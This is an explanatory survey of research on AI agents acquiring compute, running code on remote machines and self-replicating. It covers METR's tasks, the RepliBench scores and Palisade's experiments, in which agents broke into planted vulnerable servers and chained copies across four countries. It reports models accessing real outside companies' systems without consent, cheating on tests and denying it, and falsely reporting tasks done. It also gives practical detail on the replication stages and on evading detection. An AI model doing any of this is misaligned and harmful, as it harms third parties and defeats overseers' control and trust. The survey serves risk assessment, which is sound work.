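# AI agents running code on outside machines and acquiring compute

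## Running code on outside machines as a step toward self-replication

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it take a series of actions as well as produce text. Agents write and run programs, increasingly on computers that their operators do not own. Some can also open an account with a cloud company and pay for compute, the processing power (usually rented by the hour) on which models and other programs run. Researchers who study the risks of AI watch these abilities because an AI system would need them for autonomous replication, in which it obtains resources, runs copies of itself on them and keeps the copies running, with no person in control. "Self-replication" is a looser term that researchers also use for copying that a person has ordered.

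Most work on rented machines has nothing to do with replication, but it begins with the same steps that replication would, which makes it hard to decide what to permit or forbid.

### How an agent runs code

A language model takes in text and produces text. It can write a request to run a program, but it cannot run the program itself, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains. The harness, which many researchers call the "scaffold" or "scaffolding", is the software around the model that passes it tasks, runs its tool calls and returns the results. The model and harness are hard to judge separately because testing an agent tests both together, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

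AI agents have used the same basic loop for years. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes it for agents built at METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. A program called the harness sends the model a goal and a list of available actions. The model writes some reasoning, then its next action. The harness carries out that action on a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), adds the action and its outcome to the text, and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when the agent returns an answer or gets stuck.

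The model and the program in this loop don't have to share a computer. The model may run in its developer's data centre, the harness on a second machine and the program on a third. Engineers at the AI developer Anthropic made this separation a design principle, as described in *Scaling Managed Agents*, an account of a service that runs long tasks for customers. They first kept the harness and the agent's working files in one place. They later moved the harness out, and it now calls each sandbox (an isolated computing environment that should keep an agent's actions from reaching anything else) as it would any other tool. If a sandbox fails, the agent can get a new one, and one agent can direct several at once.

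When an agent runs code on an outside machine (any computer beyond the environment its operator set up for it), the model stays where it was. The agent could run programs on a thousand rented computers without copying itself to any of them.

An agent needs outbound access, meaning a network route out of its sandbox, to reach an outside machine. It usually also needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that gives access to an account or machine. Anthropic keeps credentials out of the sandbox where the agent's code runs, because an attacker who obtained them could start new sessions without the original session's restrictions.

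### What a copy consists of

The model itself is a file of numbers, called weights, that training produces. Anyone who has that file and suitable hardware can run the model. To generate text, a computer has to load the weights into fast memory and perform billions of multiplications for every few letters of output, which for large models requires specialised processors.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, counted a copy of an agent as complete only when the new machine held the weights, the software that loads them and produces answers, and the harness. They ran a model with 122 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) on two data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and a model with 27 billion on one. At one byte per parameter, the larger model's weights fill 122 gigabytes, which is too much for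 one of these processors but fits on two.

The size of large models also offers some protection. Security experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably produce a great deal of suspicious traffic. This concern applies less to small models. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, tested cheap household electronics such as television boxes, and an agent built on a model of only 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Small models still make mistakes when they have to carry out all the steps of replication in sequence. Hardware requirements therefore limit the most capable models most, and they will offer less protection as small models improve.

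### The four stages of replication

The usual way to break the problem down comes from AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of tests by a British government body. It divides autonomous replication into four capabilities, which in the order an agent might need them are:

1. Obtaining resources: getting the money or compute to run new copies.
2. Getting the weights out: extracting the model's own weights from the place where its developer keeps them. Moving data out of the place where it should stay is called exfiltration.
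3. Running a copy on a new machine: installing the weights and the harness there and starting them.
4. Keeping it running: holding on to the machine, and staying out of human control, for an extended period.

Opening accounts and buying compute fall under obtaining resources. The AI Security Institute classifies them this way, and one of its tasks in that category is signing up for an Amazon cloud account, with simulated email and text-message checks.

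Running code on outside machines is mostly relevant to the step of self-replication in which an agent runs a copy on a new machine. An agent that can install and start ordinary software on a remote computer has much of the skill it would need to install and start a model. But the skill is general, and replication takes place only if the agent installs a copy of itself, rather than something like a web shop on a rented server.

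Neither ability helps to get the weights out of a developer's data centre. They help a little with keeping a copy running, because a paid account lasts longer than a stolen one. But the cloud company can close the account and the person paying for it can stop, so an agent that depends on either has not left human control in the sense that worries people.

An agent's success at one stage is, by itself, weak evidence that it can self-replicate. According to the AI Security Institute, an agent that fails some of the component tasks probably cannot replicate, but one that passes them all still might not manage the whole process. Allowing an agent to buy compute removes one obstacle to replication, but is not enough to make the agent capable of it. The size of that obstacle depends on the other three stages.

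### Three ways to come by a machine

The stages describe what an agent can do but don't cover whether anyone agreed to it, which matters more for most practical purposes.

Suppose a biologist rents a server for a weekend and has an agent sort ten thousand photographs of birds on it. The biologist chose the machine, knows what it costs and can cancel it. If the agent makes a mistake, it is mostly the biologist's problem. Many people now routinely run code on rented machines in this way.

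Suppose a baker asks an agent for a website where customers can order cakes. The agent opens an account with a hosting company, buys a web address and publishes the site. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, and the payments company Stripe began offering this on 30 April 2026 (Cloudflare, 2026). A person must accept the terms of service, and by default the agent can spend no more than $100 a month with any one provider. The baker has agreed to a budget and a purpose, but may not learn which services the agent picked until the bill arrives. This consent is more general than choosing a particular machine, and the spending limit now constrains the agent in the way that choice used to.

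In the last case, an accountant's agent has to finish a report by morning and runs short of processing power. It breaks into the server of the dental practice next door and runs its calculations there. This is remote code execution, which means running one's own commands on another party's machine without permission. The dentist is a third party, someone who did not agree to take part in the experiment or deployment, and may not know that there is an agent on the server to switch off.

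The three cases can look alike technically. In each, an agent sends instructions to a distant computer and gets results back, and the program it runs could be identical. They differ in what the machine's owner agreed to, and neither the agent's instructions nor its operator's intentions can substitute for that agreement. This distinction became a practical concern in July 2026. Common Dreams reported that an OpenAI model had broken into two outside companies and that, days later, Anthropic disclosed unauthorised access by three of its own models during tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the instructions in the Anthropic case had described a simulated environment with no internet connection. The organisations whose systems the models accessed were real and had not agreed to it.

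### Closed and open-weight models

An agent's chance of getting a copy of itself onto any of these machines depends heavily on who holds its weights.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own systems, and customers send text to those systems and receive text back. An agent built on such a model can gain machines without gaining a copy of itself. It could create a second agent by installing another harness on a rented server and having it send requests to the same developer, but both agents would stop if the developer cut off the account. To run without the developer, the agent would have to take the weights from the developer's systems.

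Air and colleagues ran into this limit in their experiments. Agents built on closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not transfer their own weights, so the researchers gave them the weights of a model from the Chinese Qwen family to install instead. Because these agents copied a different model, "self-replication" overstates what they did, though the result is still some evidence of their skill at installing a model on a new machine.

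Qwen is an open-weight model, which means anyone may download its weights. An agent built on such a model can therefore download its own weights instead of stealing them from a guarded data centre. In some runs, the agents that Air and colleagues tested did this without any hint, fetching the weights from a public website rather than copying them from the first machine. Zhou and Freeman likewise expect that a spreading agent could either carry its weights along or download them again on arrival.

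METR's researchers use a broader term, autonomous replication and adaptation, which adds the ability to cope with new obstacles. Kinniment and colleagues defined a system as having this capability to the extent that it can make money, turn money into computing power, install its own weights and harness on new systems and improve itself, and change strategy when one fails. They deliberately left out exfiltration because they wanted a threshold, a capability level at which a policy or law requires stronger safeguards, that would still make sense after someone had leaked or stolen the weights. The same reasoning applies when a developer legally publishes the weights.

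Open-weight models need attention now, even though they are behind the best closed models. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, put the gap at 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. They also stress that the risks spread irreversibly once a developer releases the weights, and that users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. On those figures, an open-weight model may be able to do within a year what a closed model can do with a rented machine today. One of the four stages, obtaining the weights, would also take almost no work because the weights are already public.

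The risk of letting an agent buy compute therefore depends on whether it can get the model's weights. If the model is closed and its developer guards the weights well, getting them remains the hardest barrier. If the model is open-weight, the weights are already available, and compute is a large part of what the agent still needs to run a copy. The same $100 budget is riskier in the second case, although $100 does not buy many hours on the processors that a large model needs.

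### The reviewer's question

In other fields, reviewers must approve risky work before it starts. A research ethics committee asks whether the people in a study have agreed to take part and whether the likely benefit justifies the risk to them. A biosafety committee asks whether a laboratory's precautions match the organism it wants to handle. When an experiment or deployment of an AI agent needs approval from a person or board, inside or outside the developer, that reviewer would have to ask both whether affected outsiders have consented and whether the agent's containment is strong enough.

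METR's early tests included a similar role, with human overseers checking actions that would affect the real world before they went ahead. Kinniment and colleagues could do that for 48 runs, but the same method seems unlikely to work for an agent that opens accounts and starts machines through the night. This makes containment especially important. Containment means the technical and organisational measures that limit what an agent can reach and for how long, and that establish who can stop it.

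A reviewer may face a request for any of the abilities described above, from running a program on a rented server to opening accounts and buying compute without a person approving each purchase. The reviewer then has to decide which abilities to permit and under what containment.

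## Tests of the separate steps by METR and the UK AI Security Institute

Researchers usually test for self-replication one step at a time. They give an agent a task that resembles part of the process, such as starting a rented server, and record how often it succeeds. This is safer than letting an agent attempt the whole process, and it makes failures easier to explain. However, it is hard to infer from the separate scores how well an agent would do at the whole process.

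### METR's twelve tasks

In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues at METR (formerly ARC Evals) ran one of the earliest sets of these tests. They built four agents, three on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude. The simplest agent could only run commands and write down its reasoning. The other three could also browse the web and hand parts of a task to subagents, which are new sessions of the same model that start without the earlier session's memory.

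The 12 tasks ranged from finding a password in a set of files to retraining a language model to handle longer texts. One task directly measured whether an agent could run a model on an outside machine. The agent had to install GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters, on a server rented from Amazon and confirm that it produced text. METR supplied accounts for most of the tasks that needed them, including the Amazon account for this one, because agents at the time often failed to sign up for services such as email. A failure at sign-up would have hidden what the agent could do afterwards.

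Kinniment and colleagues chose 12 tasks they considered easier than replication. They reasoned that an agent able to replicate in messy real conditions would complete most or all of them, so an agent that failed most was probably far from replicating.

Each agent attempted each task once, and a person judged whether it had completed the task, partly completed it or failed. The agents completed the task in only 9 of the 48 runs, all on four easy tasks: finding the password, making a phone call through an online service, listing the most-read BBC articles and looking up an election figure on Wikipedia. The BBC result is weaker evidence than the others because METR had developed the agents' browsing tool using that task or part of it.

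No agent got GPT-J running. One rented a large server and downloaded some relevant code, and the other three made less progress. Another task tested whether an agent could make its harness restart automatically after a failure. The Claude agent issued a command that would have shut down its own harness if METR had not put a stand-in on the machine.

The agents often wrote plausible plans and carried out many of the individual steps, but they got stuck when something went wrong. More than half of one agent's uncompleted tasks ended in a loop of repeated actions. Agents also invented results, misread the causes of errors and lost track of passwords. Kinniment and colleagues thought small changes to the harness or the training might greatly reduce some of these faults, so the results were a poor guide to how future agents would perform.

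The researchers concluded that their four agents were far from being able to replicate, but that the tests could not rule out this ability in the next generation of models, meaning those with roughly 100 times as much effective compute. Effective compute counts both the processing power used in training and the efficiency of the training methods. To have good assurance that such a model could not replicate, its developer would need to test it partway through training.

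Agents could also improve without a larger model, through better harnesses or fine-tuning, which is extra training on a narrower set of examples. In METR's tests, the released version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to be more helpful and less harmful, completed a few more tasks than a pre-release version. Fine-tuning may explain the difference, but the pre-release agent could also take in much less text at once.

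The warning proved sound. In 2023 no agent properly set up a rented server, but two years later this was among the tasks that models did best. METR now also tests abilities that could speed up AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

### How RepliBench divides the problem

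The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published RepliBench, a much larger set of tests, in April 2025. Its paper describes 86 tasks in 20 families and reports results for five frontier models (the most capable available at the time). AISI's blog post about the tests instead gives 65 tasks and seven models, and its web page for the paper gives the number of families as 201, apparently because a footnote mark ran into the 20.

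AISI's researchers derived the tasks by adapting fault tree analysis, which engineers use to trace an accident back to the component failures that could cause it. They treated a model replicating across the internet as the accident, worked backwards to the four stages of replication, and divided each stage until they reached skills small enough to test.

Obtaining resources involves the widest range of skills. Besides the simulated Amazon sign-up, AISI tested whether a model could set up a bitcoin wallet and send a payment, persuade people to give it money, and pass a know-your-customer check with a fabricated identity. Banks and other financial companies use these checks to confirm that a customer is a real and identifiable person.

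The tests of getting the weights out measured whether an agent could move a model's weights to another server despite security measures, which varied in strength and sometimes included encryption. The tests of running a copy, a family called "recursive replication", measured whether an agent could install a working model and harness across a network of machines, and whether the new copy could then do the same. The second condition matters because a copy that can't make further copies leaves only one extra agent to find and switch off. One family of tests of keeping a copy running measured whether an agent could follow a fixed specification to build software that coordinates a network of machines.

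AISI ran all of these tests in a sandbox. Where it could, it simulated outside services, including the cloud providers and payment processors. It also simulated the people the models tried to persuade.

METR had let its agents use many real websites, with a person checking any action that would affect the outside world. The agents therefore met obstacles that METR had not designed, and one abandoned its sign-up with a web-hosting company after running into a security check. AISI's simulation puts nobody outside the test at risk, and researchers can repeat it as often as they like, but a simulated company has only the defences its designers thought to include. A high score on the simulated sign-up is good evidence that a model can follow the procedure, but weaker evidence that a real provider would accept the account and leave it open.

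### What the models managed in early 2025

The models did best where a service had a well-defined interface. They could navigate cloud companies' websites, choose a suitably sized machine and start it, and they handled cryptocurrency payments well. They also had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. They could write programs that spread from machine to machine and get model weights out past simple security.

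Every model failed the identity check. Models also struggled to get past more realistic defences around the weights, and to set up an agent on a new machine from scratch in a way that was robust and would last.

The identity check was probably the least durable of these obstacles. Models failed it partly because they produced crude images of identity documents, and AISI expected scores to rise substantially with the better image generators that companies released soon after the tests. A person can also remove the obstacle by passing the check and handing the account to the agent. AISI similarly wrote that models would face significant barriers in the traditional financial system without human helpers. Overcoming the other two obstacles depends more on skill with computer systems, which a helper would also need.

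Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet performed best of the five models. According to the AI Security Institute (AISI), it had a pass@10 score above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, or 9 of the 20 when AISI counted only the hardest version of each family.

### Ten attempts at one task

These figures use pass@10, which is a generous measure. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* explains that a pass@k score is the proportion of tasks that a model solved at least once in k separate attempts. Under pass@10, a model that solves a task once in ten attempts gets the same credit as a model that solves it every time.

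The effect is easy to calculate if the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chance of success in the next. Suppose a model succeeds at a task in 10% of attempts. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.35. The chance of at least one success is therefore 65%. In general, for a success rate p on each attempt:

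chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model needs to succeed in only about 7% of attempts to have an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. So Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have passed the 50% mark in 15 families while failing most of its attempts in every one of them. It probably did much better, since AISI wrote that the latest models could "reliably succeed" at many of the core tasks, but the count of 15 doesn't establish this.

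Similar pass@10 scores can also come from very different patterns of success. In a family of ten tasks, one model might always solve six and never solve the other four, for a score of 60%. Another might solve each task in 9% of attempts, for an expected score of 61%. With only one attempt per task, the first model would still score 60%, but the second model's expected score would be 9%.

Whether pass@10 is the right measure depends on whether the agent can try again after failing. An agent that makes a mistake on a sign-up form can usually fill it in again. An agent that fails to copy weights out of a guarded data centre may set off an alarm, and its operator may then switch it off. For a step like that, the success rate on the first attempt is more informative.

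### Newer scores

AISI published its next results in December 2025, in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its researchers ran RepliBench on the five best-performing frontier models in the third quarter of that year. The report labels the models A to E without naming them. The table gives the best score any of the five reached in each domain.

| Domain | Best score, third quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|
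| Obtaining weights | 80% |
| Obtaining compute | 84% |
| Running a copy on new compute | 46% |
| Keeping access to that compute | 70% |

AISI describes the models as good at the early stages of replication and weak at the later ones. The results clearly support this for running a copy, where the best model failed more often than it succeeded. They support it less well for keeping access, where the 70% success rate is close to the 80% for obtaining weights. These are success rates, but the earlier figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet are counts of the families in which it passed a certain mark, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't directly measure progress.

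AISI also tracked a fixed group of 11 of the 20 families over time, which shows the trend better. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on this group. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI generally ran each task ten times per model, so a few lucky runs are unlikely to explain a rise this large.

Both models that scored above 60% were closed. AISI estimated from outside data on general ability that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to eight months. If the gap is similar for replication tasks, open-weight models would have reached the same level by about early 2026.

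### Several steps in a row

To replicate, an agent would have to complete every step, so it can do well on each separate test and still usually fail at the whole process. For example, if there are five steps and an agent succeeds at each one 80% of the time, its chance of completing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, assuming the steps are independent.

Multiplying the four best scores from late 2025 in the same way gives 0.80 × 0.84 × 0.46 × 0.70, or about 22%. This is not a reliable estimate of a real model's chance of replicating, because the four scores may belong to different models, each is an average over easier and harder tasks, and the tasks are simpler than real replication. The calculation is more useful for comparing the steps. If the score for running a copy rose from 46% to 84%, the product would rise to 40%. If the weights were already public and that step dropped out, the product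 would rise only to 27%. On these numbers, running a copy was a bigger obstacle than obtaining the weights.

However, independence is a strong assumption. In the earlier example, an agent had an 80% success rate on each of five steps. If its failures always fell in the same runs, perhaps because some computer systems were hard for it throughout, it would complete the whole sequence in 80% of runs. If every run instead had exactly one failure, and these failures were spread evenly across the steps, it would never complete the sequence. The same five scores are therefore consistent with any overall success rate from 0% to 80%, and only a test of the full sequence can narrow that range.

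Retries also make a large difference. An agent that succeeds at a step 80% of the time, and can try again once if it fails, gets through that step 96% of the time. Its chance of completing five such steps rises from 33% to 82%. A weaker agent that succeeds at each step only 10% of the time has a 1 in 100,000 chance of completing five steps without retries, but about a 12% chance with up to ten attempts at each step.

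Attempts can also accumulate when many agents try. If one agent has a 1% chance of completing the whole process, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent agents completes it is 63%. People run popular models far more than a hundred times a day, but hardly any of those runs involve an attempt to replicate. The number of attempts therefore depends heavily on what models tend to do and what people ask them to do, neither of which RepliBench measures.

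### Why the scores can be too high

The most obvious reason is that the tests are easier than reality. AISI calls them simplified versions of the real actions and judged in December 2025 that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. A replicating system would have to complete several actions in sequence while staying undetected. A cloud company's staff can close a suspicious account days after it opens, so a task that ends when the account opens doesn't test whether the system can keep it.

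Separate tests can also miss problems that arise between steps. When researchers test one step, they usually prepare the starting position, with the right files and accounts in place. In a full sequence, the agent would have to begin each step with whatever it had left itself from the previous step. METR's early agents did this poorly, and often left out essential information, such as an account password, when one session handed work to another. Later models are much better at long tasks, but a test of one step gives little information about how much better they are at passing work along.

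Models may also pass a test by cheating. In July 2026 AISI reported on cheating in its tests of hacking skill. All five frontier models it checked had cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Those results don't show that models cheated on RepliBench, but cheating could go undetected in any test that checks only the final result. To rule it out, researchers have to read the transcripts.

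AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* points out that even a perfect score would not show whether a model would try to replicate without being instructed to.

### Why the scores can be too low

Some models failed RepliBench tasks that they might have been able to do. AISI found several kinds of "task avoidance". Some models reported that they had finished a task when they had taken no action. Others left out parts that seemed ethically dubious, refused to continue after noticing that they were in a simulation, or stopped early.

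A model's refusal to steal weights, though usually good news, is a source of error in a test of ability, because someone with access to the weights can train the refusals away. In 2023, METR's overseers overrode refusals so that the results would reflect the agents' ability rather than their willingness. In one long run, which tested whether an agent could deceive a consenting volunteer by email, about 6% of the agent's actions were refusals that the overseers overrode.

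Simulations make the problem worse if models can recognise them. In April 2026 AISI reported on an experiment in which it ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, inside one of its sandboxes. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was. A model that can infer this much about its surroundings can presumably also tell that it is being tested.

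A model might then underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Models can do this when told to. AISI searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests for signs of unprompted sandbagging. It found no case in which a model wrote about intending to underperform, although in a few cases models noticed the test and acted differently. The search relied on an automated monitor that read what the models wrote, so it would have missed a model that underperformed without showing it in its text. Sandbagging therefore looks like a small source of error in the 2025 scores, smaller than ordinary refusals.

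Results also depend on how much compute testers allow, and most tests of agents stop a run at a fixed limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) found that a higher limit changes an agent's measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can do* reports that success rates rose by up to 25 percent across seven sets of tests, and that newer models gained more than older ones. An agent with a large stolen or donated budget could run for longer than most testers would pay for.

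The harness also affects how well an agent performs. On a well-known set of software tasks, AISI compared agents using a minimal harness with agents using the best one available from outside developers. In late 2024 the better harness raised the average success rate by almost 40%, though the difference has since narrowed. A test with one harness therefore gives a lower limit on what the model could do with a better one. Kinniment and colleagues made this argument in 2023, advising anyone assessing a planned model to consider the most capable agent that people might build from it.

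Finally, the tests assume a particular route. AISI treats failure on the component tasks as evidence of inability only "under the model we are considering", meaning its own breakdown of the problem. A low score on the hardest step may not matter if the agent finds a different route or a person does that step for it. AISI warned in its paper that the ability to replicate could soon emerge with human assistance.

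There is no reason to expect the errors in the two directions to cancel out. For the models of 2025, the simplicity of the tests was probably the larger error, because the best model failed to run a copy in more than half of its attempts even in a simplified setting, and real providers and security staff would have made the task harder. For the models of late 2026, the age of the scores is a more basic problem.

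### How close the tests are to their ceiling

According to the published scores, AI agents could still improve on RepliBench in the third quarter of 2025. The best score in any domain was 84%, and the score for running a copy was below 50%. The highest achievable score may be somewhat lower than 100%, since bugs in a test can make some tasks impossible to pass.

AISI has published many other results since then, but its list of posts up to late October 2026 includes no newer RepliBench scores. Models have since improved a great deal at related work. In May 2026 AISI reported that two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in one of its sets of hacking tests. The longest of those tasks would take a human expert 12 hours. In November 2025 AISI had estimated that the length of task models could handle in these tests was doubling every eight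 months. It later cut the estimated doubling time by about half, and the two new models were well ahead of even that faster trend.

Hacking tests and replication tests measure different things, and a model can be excellent at finding weaknesses in software but unable to produce a convincing identity document. But models scored lowest in 2025 on installing a working copy on a new machine, which takes much the same skill with servers and software as hacking. In separate experiments in 2026, agents also copied models to other machines from start to finish under controlled conditions. The best current models would therefore probably score well above 46% on running a copy. Some parts of RepliBench may no longer separate strong models from weaker ones, though it's impossible to say how many without new scores.

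The tests are most informative when models fail them. AISI designed RepliBench partly to support what it calls inability-based safety cases, which are arguments that a model is safe because it lacks the skill to cause a particular harm. Developers can make that argument for a model that fails several essential steps, and some company policies give such test results a formal role. If a model passes nearly every test, developers can't make the argument, and a reviewer needs results from the full sequence of steps in an environment with realistic security. In 2025, AISI listed such full-sequence tests as future work and acknowledged that the complexity of real systems makes them hard to build.

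## Experiments in which models copied themselves to other machines

Tests of single steps don't show whether an agent would complete all of them in a row. Since March 2025, several research groups have tested longer sequences by having an agent put a working model on another machine and then checking whether the model answered. In most of these experiments, the other machine was a container or a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer but can share hardware with the agent's machine. The results differ partly because some researchers made the target much easier to enter than others did, and because some agents copied their own model while others copied a different one.

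### Copying to a prepared machine

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether existing models could make a running copy of themselves on a machine the models already had access to. They connected 32 models to the same general-purpose harness and gave each resulting agent ten attempts. They chose models with public weights so that a copy could run without the developer.

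The researchers told the agents what to achieve but not how. An agent had to identify its own components, copy its weights and harness to the target machine, find out which software the machine lacked, and install it. An attempt succeeded if the copied model and harness ran and answered requests without relying on the original.

Eleven of the 32 agents copied themselves to another machine. Larger models did better. One with 14 billion parameters succeeded in one of ten attempts, and one with 123 billion succeeded in seven of ten, though these rates are rough because there were so few attempts. Models with greater general ability also succeeded more often, and no model below a certain score on a public benchmark copied itself.

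This is good evidence that by early 2025 some freely available models, including one small enough for a personal computer, could install themselves on a cooperative machine. The result was surprising because OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their models could do only a few of the component tasks. Pan and colleagues pointed out that the two companies' results were hard to reproduce because the companies had published little about their harnesses. Results also depend on the task. The RepliBench tests from AISI required a sturdier installation and were harder for models.

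The Fudan experiment covers a small part of the problem. The agent already had the weights, and the target machine was free to use, undefended and unmonitored. In some further trials, the researchers added obstacles (missing software, a restricted network and too little disk space), and some agents overcame them. An attempt could also count as a success without the copy making another copy. Pan and colleagues argued that the copy could have done so because it had the same abilities as the original. That is plausible, but it would need a separate test.

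### Palisade's agents break in first

A year later, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, gave their agents no access to the target machine. The agents had to break into it and then install a complete copy of themselves. The researchers also wanted to know whether that copy could do the same to another machine.

In the main experiments, the agent worked in one container and the target ran in another on the same server. The target hosted a web application in which the researchers had planted one security flaw. They gave the agent its instructions and the target's address, then left it alone. They ran more than 1,000 experiments in total, varying the model, the wording of the task and the flaw. They counted an experiment as a success if the new copy of the model answered requests.

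The table gives the results against the first target. The fourth column leaves out runs in which the model refused the task, as the researchers did in their headline figures. The last column includes those runs.

| Model | Runs (refusals) | Working copies | Success, refusals excluded | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 (0) | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 (6) | 6 | 16% | 14% |
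| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 (4) | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 (3) | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 (42) | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 (46) | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 124 (77) | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | 26 (1) | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion parameters | 31 (0) | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 59 (11) | 16 | 33% | 27% |

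The success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6% with Opus 4 to 81% with Opus 4.6, nine months later. The number of runs is small, but the change is too large for luck to explain. The 95% confidence intervals calculated from the run counts are about 2% to 18% for Opus 4 and 65% to 90% for Opus 4.6.

The newer models improved mostly at the ordinary work of moving very large files and getting software to run, which the best models also found hardest in RepliBench. Almost none of the improvement came from breaking in, since Opus 4 had already gained full control of the target in all 36 of its runs. It transferred the weights in only 8 of those runs and had a working copy in 2. Opus 4.5 transferred the weights in 32 of 37 runs but then usually failed to get the model to respond. Opus 4.6 transferred them in 35 of 36 runs and completed the whole task in 29.

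The closed models in the table installed the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model instead of themselves, so their scores measure how well an agent can break into a vulnerable machine and set up a different model there. Air and colleagues treated these scores as a preview of what open-weight models will be able to do once they are as capable, which seems reasonable.

Some of the scores are hard to compare because the agents had different tasks and harnesses. GPT-5.4 and the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model both scored 33%, but GPT-5.4 had to move and start a model of about 119 gigabytes, while the Qwen agent copied its own much smaller model. The open-weight agents also handed the copying to a second agent, because a single session would have run out of room for text. Many runs with the largest Qwen model failed at or soon after that handover, so a better harness might raise the open-weight scores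 without any change to the models.

Excluding refusals gives a better measure of what a model can do, while the 15% figure, which includes them, better estimates how often GPT-5.4 would have done this when asked. For open-weight models, the higher figure, which excludes refusals, is the safer guide, because users can train refusals away and because how often the models refused in these experiments depended heavily on how the task was described.

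### Chains of copies

To test whether copies could make more copies, Air and colleagues saved the state of a target after a successful run, then started an attack from that saved state on another target with a different flaw. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded in 19% of runs in the first round, 9% in the second and 6% in the third. The copies could mostly still break in, but failed more often while moving and starting the model.

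Each later round began from a saved success, so these figures don't measure how often an agent would complete an unbroken chain. If the rounds were independent, an agent with one attempt at each would complete all three about one time in a thousand. Retries or a more capable model would raise that rate a lot.

The researchers also ran a chain of copies across four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, rented from three cloud companies. They planted a different security flaw on each machine except the Canadian one. There they started an agent built on the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a single set of instructions. The agent broke into the American machine, installed its own weights and harness there, and started the copy. That copy did the same on the Finnish machine, and the copy there did the same on the Indian one. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with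 no human action after the start. The last copy was still working when the researchers ended the experiment.

A single chain proves that a model can copy itself from one machine to another, but not how often this would happen. It is also the clearest case so far of a model replicating itself in the strict sense, since the weights that arrived in India were the same ones that started in Canada. The experiment harmed no outsiders because the researchers had rented all the machines and set each copy's next target in advance.

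### How weak the targets were

Most outside criticism concerns how easy the targets were to enter. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive cybersecurity, compared such test environments to jelly and thought the outcome might look far less alarming in a company network with even moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues concede that each target had a single, easily exploited flaw and none of the defences that normally surround a live web application. The applications also stored the credential for the underlying server where an intruder could find it, which real applications rarely do.

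Palisade responds that the experiment was mainly about what happens after a break-in, and that other research already shows models getting better at breaking in. The step-by-step results support the first claim. If almost every model can enter the target, differences between their final scores must come from the copying. But because the target is easy to enter, the 81% is closer to the success rate for installing a model once an agent is inside, and can't be used as an estimate for any defended network.

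Separate tests in June 2026 made the break-in somewhat more realistic. Researchers gave agents built on 19 open-weight and closed models only the network addresses of 300 servers, each running a vulnerable service alongside one or three secure ones, so the agents had to find the weak point as well as exploit it. They got in 10.7% to 69.3% of the time, depending on the model, and models with better general abilities tended to do better. The tests address only part of the objection, because every server still had a way in and the agents didn't have to copy anything.

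Finding a suitable machine may be harder than breaking into it. Few servers on the public internet have processors large enough to run the models in Palisade's tests. Air and colleagues think that finding such servers that are also reachable and vulnerable is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, but they didn't test this.

A company could notice a copy in progress from heavy use of expensive processors or from network traffic, but these might not stand out at companies that work with AI, which constantly move and run large models. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. Air and colleagues compare this with the median of 10 days that companies take to detect an intrusion, but that figure covers intrusions in general, most of which are much harder to notice than a 119-gigabyte transfer.

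Experts who spoke to Live Science worried more about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks than about models moving between machines on their own. This somewhat weakens the objection about soft targets. A criminal's agent doesn't need to be able to break into a well-defended bank, because there are plenty of badly maintained machines and it can try another whenever it fails. Even if most companies had strong defences, copies could still spread among the rest.

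### A worm that runs on stolen compute

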